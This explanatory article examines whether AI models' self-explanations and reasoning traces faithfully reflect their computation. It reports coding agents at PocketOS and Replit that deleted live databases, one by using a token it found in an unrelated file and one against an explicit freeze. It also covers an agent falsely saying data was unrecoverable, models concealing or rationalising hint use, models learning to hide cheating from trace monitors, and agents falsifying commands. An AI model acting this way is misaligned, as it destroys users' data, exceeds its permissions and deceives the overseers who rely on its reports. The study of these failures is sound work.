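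A sentence about carrying can be part of the calculation or an explanation produced afterwards, and the wording alone does not show which. Even when it is part of the calculation, it is incomplete. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" still has to work out the 15, perhaps from a table of final digits and a rough estimate. Written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced the answer, but Dalton did not investigate this. The study covers only one family of models, and only working that the models finished.

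### Training a model to describe its internals

If models explain themselves badly because nothing in training rewards accuracy about their internals, rewarding that accuracy might help. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). They used interpretability methods to establish facts about a *target* model, then trained an *explainer* model to state those facts in words while keeping the target frozen. When a model explains itself in this study, the explainer is a copy of the target with extra training, so the researchers acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

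The explainers learned three tasks:

- The explainer receives a feature from inside the target and has to describe what kind of text makes it active, such as names of cities.
- The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

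The task with hints concerns only the target's input-output behaviour, since anyone could find the answer by deleting the hint and asking the target again. The tasks with features and replaced activations concern its internals.

For the last two tasks, the main target was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives the share of predictions that were completely right:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
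|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made most of the difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to matter in about half. But a trained Qwen3-8B explained Qwen3-8B better than a trained model of similar size from another family did, an advantage Li and colleagues call *privileged access*.

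Li and colleagues conclude from their results for features that a model explains a target better when its activations are similar to the target's. Here the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, against 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at best 74.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative. But two close relatives of the target, an earlier release and a version tuned to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1, so on this measure they explained the target as well as it explained itself. A model has similar activations to its own by default, and so does a near-copy, which makes the advantage more modest than the word "privileged" suggests. It is still useful, because Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on various measures with only 0.8%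 of the training features, so a developer might need far fewer costly examples.

An explainer trained this way can only be as accurate as the methods that supply its training answers. On another measure, which tests how well a description predicts when a feature is active, Llama-3.1-8B slightly outscored the reference descriptions it had learned from, and the researchers attribute this to errors in those descriptions. They also never asked the model to explain a whole calculation. Claude could perhaps be trained to describe its addition using attribution graphs as the reference, but it would then learn the graphs' errors too. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

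### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran its prediction test on self-explanations produced without special training by 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Observers then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The observers were five other language models, so the results don't show whether people would benefit as much.

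There were 7,000 such pairs of questions, nearly all from real datasets on health, employment, income and banking, with some moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The paper scores the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they deliver:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of the possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

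To test whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, the study had other models that had given the same answer explain it. Their explanations helped less than the model's own, even when the other models were stronger. So the self-explanations contained some information about the model that an outsider would have missed.

In about 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

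That failure shows up because the stated principle makes a wrong prediction. The same test would not catch the error in Claude's account of its addition. Someone using that account to predict the model's answer to 47+38 would carry the 1, get 85, and very probably be right. The explanation would not have helped her, since she could have added the numbers without it. But the test compares only answers, and carrying gives the same answer as the model's own method whenever the model adds correctly.

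The two encouraging results don't imply each other. An explanation can improve predictions of a model's behaviour even if the internal steps it describes never took place. An explanation can also be right that replacing certain activations would turn "France" into "Italy" without helping anyone predict a diagnosis.

The studies come closest to conflict on the hint task, because it also concerns behaviour and untrained Qwen3-8B almost always failed it. Yet in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from untrained models of the same family helped observers. The results probably differ because of what the models had to mention. Explanations of diagnoses in the training text often cite acceptable reasons such as a patient's age, whereas people who explain an answer seldom say that they took it from a hint.

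## An AI agent asked why it deleted a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands as well as write text. This one was the coding assistant Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day on the social network X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

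The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, a single request to delete a *volume*, or unit of storage. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and apparently destroyed the backups too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

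The backups only appeared to be lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps copies at another site and that it recovered the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact, and that Crane announced it on the Sunday. By then he had asked the agent why it deleted the volume and had published its reply as a "written confession".

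### The confession, sentence by sentence

Some sentences in the reply are about events that leave a record, while others are about what happened inside the model. The table follows the order of the reply, which Crane says he copied word for word.

| What the agent wrote | What could settle it | What the published accounts establish |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction said never to guess | The written instructions | Crane says the rules it cited match them |
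| "I guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging | The model's internals | Nothing |
| It didn't check whether other environments shared the volume | The log of its commands | Crane published only the deletion command |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | The log of its commands | The same |
| A rule forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them | The written instructions | Crane says the rules it cited match them |
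| Deleting a volume is "irreversible" | An attempt to recover the data | Railway recovered it |
| "you never asked me to delete anything" | The user's messages | Crane and Railway agree |
| It decided on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch | The log for the order of events, the internals for the purpose | The order, but not the purpose |
| It should have asked first | A judgement about good conduct | Nobody disputes it |
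| "I didn't understand what I was doing" | The model's internals | Nothing |

The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and Crane treats this as a plain admission. But the rule it quoted at most length is about git, a system for managing versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. The agent argued that the rule still applied because deleting a volume is far worse than the git commands it mentions. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but a lawyer for one of the companies might well contest it.

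The sentences about an inner process are harder to interpret. "I guessed" could mean that the model's activations represented the volume as belonging to staging. Or the activations may have represented nothing about the volume's environment, and the model produced a command of a kind that often follows an error. Either could lead to the same request. The sentence about not understanding doesn't fit well with the first possibility, because an agent that expected the deletion to affect only staging had a wrong understanding of what it was doing, rather than none.

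Claims like these can easily be repeated as facts about an incident. Crane writes that the agent decided to "fix" the problem, putting the word in quotation marks as the confession does. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step. The only evidence either offers of the agent's purpose is its reply and the order of events. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

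The reply also leaves out that the agent took an access token from an unrelated file and used it for something its owners never intended. The deletion could not have happened as it did without that step, so someone who relied on the reply alone would have missed the most important fact for preventing a repeat.

### What each party needed to know

On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The firms needed that data back, and even an accurate account of the agent's reasoning would not have helped them.

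Railway needed to know what request it had received and which token was used. According to Abdelwahab, the token gave access to everything in the account, and the request went through an old route that deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since added the same delay to the old route, which helps regardless of why the agent sent the request.

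Abdelwahab also explains the agent's behaviour by saying that a next word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does". This applies to every output of every language model, so it does little to explain why this agent deleted the database.

Cursor and Anthropic had more reason to make a technical demand, since they would want to know why written rules had failed to stop the agent and how often this happens. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", only for the agent to acknowledge the instruction and then run more commands. The confession is little help in answering these questions because it shows that the model could quote the rules after the deletion, but not how the rules had affected its actions beforehand.

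Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel. Lawyers would have to determine how to divide responsibility among several companies, and some of the facts they need are disputed. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both a deployer of the system and a party harmed by it.

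These disputes depend on token settings, contracts, and what each company had promised or warned about. In its confession, the agent takes all the blame, but it can't pay damages. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately when it had just contributed to a major mistake.

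Crane used the confession as testimony. He called it "the agent on the record, in writing", and it supported his complaint that he had bought the best model, given it explicit safety rules, and lost his data anyway. It worked well as a response to a social demand because the agent acknowledged the wrong and that Crane had not asked for the deletion. He called for changes such as confirmation before a deletion, restricted tokens and backups stored elsewhere, but he could have justified them all from the request and the token, without the confession. He told ABC News that he would still use AI every day despite the incident.

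### What the agent could reread

When Crane asked his question, the model would normally have received it along with the transcript of the session, which includes the instructions, his earlier messages, the agent's commands and their results. The agent could report sending a deletion request by reading the transcript, and so could anyone else who had it. If Crane had given the transcript to a different model and asked, "Why did you do this?", that model might well have confessed too.

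The transcript doesn't contain the computation that selected the request. It would contain reasons only if the agent had written them down before acting, and Crane's post doesn't quote any such reasons.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes this a general argument. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again to generate the explanation, as it does for any other text. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the first output. If the model can't access these while generating the explanation, Sarkar argues, the explanation cannot reflect them "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism.

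Sarkar calls such statements *exoplanations*, because they are outside the output they appear to explain. He thinks even the word "justification" suggests too much reflection, and describes them as samples from texts that have "the shape of justifications".

The weakest part of Sarkar's argument is the claim about access. In the standard design, a language model keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, or recomputes them from the same text, and uses them as it writes later ones. Some of what led to the deletion request could therefore have influenced the confession, though this doesn't show that it did. Sarkar's argument was meant to rule out accurate self-explanation in advance, but this possibility means that experiments are needed to settle the question.

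The experiments partly contradict Sarkar. Some self-explanations help observers predict a model's answers better than explanations by other models do, and models can learn to describe some of their own internals. Sarkar cites a study in which self-explanations performed about as well as LIME at identifying the important parts of an input. He counts LIME as a true explanation of the mechanism, although it never examines weights or activations. If LIME can qualify without examining them, a self-explanation that performs equally well deserves some credit too.

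A weaker version of the argument still holds. A self-explanation can be wrong without anything in its wording showing it, as when Claude described carrying the 1. The encouraging results also come from short questions and narrow tasks, which are very different from a coding session that ends in an accident.

Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know how the formula works, and cares much less about how the model came up with it. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain its output should first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against what it wrote. A reply to Crane that followed this pattern could have listed the commands, the rules and the safer alternatives without claiming to know that the agent had guessed, a claim Crane couldn't check.

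### Replit's agent and Grok

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

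"Panicked", like "guessed", is a claim about an inner process, and Lemkin had no way to check it. He could check the agent's statement that rolling back to an earlier version of the data would not work. The statement was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. It could have done more harm than anything the agent wrote about panic, because someone who believed it might have given up on the data. It was not a self-explanation, but it came in the same conversation from the same apparently remorseful agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge what the AI told him.

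Both agents made the damage sound more permanent than it was. The way people question them may contribute to this. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team, and advises against forcing a model to admit mistakes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* mentions earlier findings that AI agents can be sycophantic, and notes the apologetic language of Cursor's reply. A model that tends to give users what they seem to want will probably admit guilt to an angry user, whether or not the details are right.

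Sometimes the relevant facts are not in the text at all. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked why, Grok gave several conflicting reasons, including its statements about Gaza and a technical error. Musk replied that the suspension was a mistake and that Grok didn't know the reason for it. The decision was made outside the model, so even perfect access to its own activations would not have helped. Grok could have reported the reason reliably only if someone had put it in the prompt or given Grok a way to look it up.

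### Changing the instructions instead of asking

xAI had used a better method the month before. On 8 July 2025, Grok produced hateful posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reprints a statement in which the company describes how it looked for the cause. Its engineers ran *ablations*, which means that they removed parts of Grok's instructions to see what difference this made, along with other experiments. They traced the behaviour to three passages:

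- One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

According to the statement, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The instruction about tone was especially harmful because it made Grok follow the earlier posts when it should have refused.

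This is a counterfactual explanation based on experiments. If Grok behaves badly with a line in its instructions and well without it, the line makes a difference, whatever Grok might write about its motives. The engineers also learned what to change. But the experiments cover only input-output behaviour, and the claim that Grok ignored its "core values" goes beyond what deleting a line could establish. The statement gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the effects were. xAI also published it through @grok, the chatbot's own account, so a reader could easily have taken it for another self-explanation.

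An engineer with the full log could examine the PocketOS incident in the same way. She could recreate the session in a sealed copy of the system, stop just before the deletion, and let the model continue a hundred times. She could then repeat this with an added line stating that the live database used the same volume. If the agent deleted the volume much less often, the result would give some support to "I guessed that it would only affect staging" as a description of its behaviour. The support would be modest, because the warning might prevent the deletion whatever had caused it. She could also remove the credential error, or move the rule against guessing closer to the end of the instructions, and compare the effects. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any such test.

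Investigators of a much larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, also relied mainly on records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers. Records can be misleading too, since about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

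## Reasoning shown to users alongside a model's answer

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' *reasoning traces*. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Many chatbots now show users something similar. This text seems more trustworthy than a confession because the model writes it before answering, when nobody has yet accused it of a mistake.

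What users see may be the trace itself, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote afterwards. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) give an example of each for one calculus problem from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology:

- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone can read, wrote a long trace. It recalled a rule for integrals of this form, questioned whether the rule was always valid, derived it again, and ended by considering how to format the answer.
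- A different model, GPT-4o-mini, summarised the trace. The summary leaves out the doubts and the second derivation. It also calls the integrand symmetric, which is false. The trace had correctly called the limits of integration symmetric.
- A third model, DeepSeek-V3, received the problem and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. It never saw the trace.

Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the raw traces. Someone who sees only a summary cannot tell what it omits or gets wrong.

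### What a trace has to do with the answer

The reasoning a model writes out can influence its answer, but it omits most of the model's computation. Some of that computation may settle the answer before the model starts writing its reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers tried to predict each model's answers to two-choice questions from its activations just before it began reasoning in writing. They scored the predictions by how often a case that ended in "yes" ranked above a case that ended in "no", so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles.

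Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6% on the logic puzzles, but made almost no difference on anachronisms (87.4% without it and 87.8% with it). This suggests that the model worked out many of the logic answers while writing, but had most of its answers about anachronisms before it started.

Even reasoning that a model doesn't need can change its answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

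The researchers also altered a model's activations, pushing them towards "yes" while it judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The model had correctly answered "no" before the intervention, but it now answered "yes", and its trace supported this with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The trace contained an invented reason for an answer that the intervention had caused. In a reasoning model, the same kind of intervention rarely changed the answer, so the result may not apply to the systems that most people use.

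Traces can be incomplete without any interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) documents models that made an error in a trace and later corrected it without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct perimeter, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps.

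### The hint test

Researchers can't list everything that influences an answer, so they often plant one influence and check whether the trace mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, count the hint as having influenced it. Otherwise, set the case aside.
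4. Read the second trace to see whether it mentions the hint.

The score is the share of cases influenced by the hint in which the trace mentions it. Like other tests that edit the input, this one examines only the model's input-output behaviour.

Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also used reinforcement learning that made models exploit hints more often, and the traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

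Despite those poor figures, reasoning models mentioned hints much more often than models without reasoning training in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Barez and colleagues give the study's rates as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Twelve models in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in more than 10,000 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the traces from those cases as acknowledging the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

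Young also used a second method. It searched the traces for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the traces without such phrases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
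| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question mark this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth type of hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It rarely worked, and there was no text for a trace to mention.)

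The two methods give different rates because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for C on chemical grounds could be counted by the first method but not the second. The choice of method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of the 12 models by phrase search (98.9%) but the seventh highest by Claude's judgement (68.3%).

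DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% by Claude's judgement, almost twice its 39% in the Anthropic study. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. The higher score therefore does not establish that the model had become more open. Chua and Evans reported 59% for the same model. A single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which hints and which judge produced it.

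### Traces compared with final answers

Many users read the answer without opening the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the answers from the same experiment separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, 55.4% had such words only in the trace, 32.4% in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer.

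One question was about the share of Americans who consider it very important to have media free of government censorship. It came with a hint that unauthorised access to the answer key had shown B to be correct. In its trace, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated the hint and concluded that the answer should be B, but its answer was only the letter B. DeepSeek-R1 also chose B, and its answer included a statement that it had relied on the hint.

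In some cases the answer was misleading as well as incomplete. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, its trace gave medical reasons for option B, but a hint pointed to D. Its answer then defended D by claiming that dilute urine leaves fewer minerals on the catheter. According to Young, that argument appears nowhere in the trace. A user who asked for the reason would get this physiological explanation and would not learn about the hint.

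The 55.4% probably makes concealment look more common than it was. Most of the strongest discrepancies came from answers with no explanation, such as the single letter B, and the prompt had asked the models to select exactly one answer. The word search is also crude. It counted "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" as signs of certain hints, though these words turn up in ordinary reasoning, especially in traces thousands of tokens long, but it also missed paraphrases. Young describes the traces as a second stream of generated text rather than a view of the models' internals.

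Mentioning a hint didn't stop a model from following it. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models whose answers most often mentioned the hint, yet it followed the professor's wrong suggestion on 328 of 498 questions. Readers who saw the hint mentioned did have a chance to discount the answer.

### Limits of the hint test

A model could mention every planted hint and still leave out other influences. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a low score as evidence of unfaithfulness, but they don't treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful traces are.

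The test also excludes every case where the answer stays the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many traces in these cases didn't mention the hint. They count these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, which is debatable because an account of what led to an answer need not mention a hint that made no difference.

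Newer models may also follow hints too rarely for the test to be useful. Anthropic has written that Claude Opus 4 uses hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models did, which made the company's existing tests less informative. The blog post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes Anthropic's conclusion that such tests no longer work.

### Judging an answer with the help of a trace

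None of these tests involved users. Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing a trace helps people notice that an AI is wrong. They recruited high school graduates, who would struggle to solve problems from the engineering entrance exam on their own. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight such problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics were correct. The researchers chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were wrong, and paid participants a fixed fee plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

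The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and arguments for and against the answer.

The table shows how often people accepted R1's answers. The shares come from the paper's figures for *recall* (the share of right answers that people accepted) and *precision* (the share of accepted answers that were right). Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

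$$\text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the full trace, this is 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9, or about 55%. The paper also reports these shares directly, and its values differ by less than two points. *False trust* is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
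|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and in the introduction they write that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their results don't fit this well, because people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust of any group. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, because someone who accepted answers by tossing a coin would score about 50%. But if people can't tell right answers from wrong ones without a trace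 and do somewhat better with one, they have got some information from the trace.

The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. People who saw it judged answers as accurately overall as people who saw arguments for and against, but those who saw the arguments rejected more of the wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, as it often is in medicine, the arguments for and against look preferable.

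The sample is too small to settle this. Each share of accepted answers is based on about 100 judgements, so a two-point difference amounts to two judgements. The standard error of the difference between two shares is about 7 points, and larger if each person's eight judgements tend to be similar. The 15-point rise for right answers is therefore just large enough to distinguish from chance. None of the differences for wrong answers is large enough, including the apparent advantage of seeing both sides.

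The participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries, and 56.5% of the full traces. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations with no information about how R1 had reached its answer, and with instructions to defend the answer even when the answer was wrong. Unlike placebic explanations, they were full of relevant mathematics, but they met the demand for understanding without describing R1.

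Some traces that people found unhelpful may still have helped them judge the answers. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have worked as a warning, which a tidy summary could remove.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

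Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They call a trace faithful if it correctly describes the causes that matter most in the underlying computation, even if it doesn't report every step. The answer must depend on each step of the written reasoning, so a step explains nothing if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The trace must also include every critical cause. They ask for sound reasoning too, but less strictly, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning.

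They also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods to estimate how often researchers assume that traces are faithful. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The first version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), had reported 24.4% overall. The newer count separates papers that rely on this assumption from those that only show traces to readers as explanations, which were another 15.2%.

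METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) disputes the conclusion, often drawn from such findings, that traces are useless for analysing and monitoring AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value. But it considers consistent faithfulness a very high bar, which most safety analyses might not need. It prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate results and plan.

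On this view, the main question is whether the model needs the scratchpad for the task. A hint such as "the answer is C" requires no working out, so it can change the answer without appearing in the trace. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. The usual hint test may therefore show traces at their least informative.

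Barez and colleagues accept that on hard tasks the trace may be a necessary part of the computation, and they recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring. They add that a model might rely on its trace in one context but not in another, so researchers should test faithfulness task by task. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots. Writing more tokens gives a model more computation, so a trace can improve the answer even if its words don't describe how the model reached it.

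Another objection to Barez and colleagues is that people rationalise too, and nobody demands a faithful account of what happened in their brains. They reply that in critical fields, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue aims that never appear in its output. Researchers are also free to examine a model's activations, whereas it would be wrong to inspect a person's thoughts at will.

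Much of the dispute over reasoning traces can be resolved by specifying who is reading them. A doctor might receive a correct diagnosis and a textbook argument for it, even though the model reached the diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones in its training data. The argument could still help her check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues warn that she may then trust the system too much, and that the argument can hide errors that only the model's actual computation would reveal. For example, the trace is weak evidence about whether the model reacts to the hospital's name on the scan.

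Overseers at AI companies read reasoning traces, usually with another model's help, to catch agents that cheat or break rules. They don't need a full account of any single answer. If a trace contains a plan to use a leaked answer key, an overseer can check the log for the corresponding commands, and finding such plans is useful even if they appear in only some of the bad cases. An overseer learns much less from a trace that contains nothing suspicious, because the model may not have needed to write its plan down. Users are usually in this weaker position, since they see a trace that looks reasonable and have to decide whether to accept the answer.

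Overseers with access to a model's internals can also check its activations for influences that the trace omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied answers that matched a hint the trace never mentioned. They trained classifiers on the activations of three small models to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Classifiers that used activations from the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. Those that used activations from before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5 nano. A stronger language model might have matched the end-of-trace classifiers, and training the classifiers required many examples in which the researchers already knew the hint's effect.

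Using traces for oversight can also make them less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues that rewarded models during training for traces a monitor rated harmless. The models kept cheating but learned to write traces that looked harmless. Monitoring can also become harder for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

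## The reasons given in a US credit denial letter

US law requires the reasons in a credit denial letter to be accurate, whereas a chatbot's reasoning trace comes with no such guarantee. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to tell people why they were denied credit. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a machine learning model made the decision.

Lawyers call the letter an *adverse action notice*. A lender must generally send one when it turns down an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice, which must either give the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

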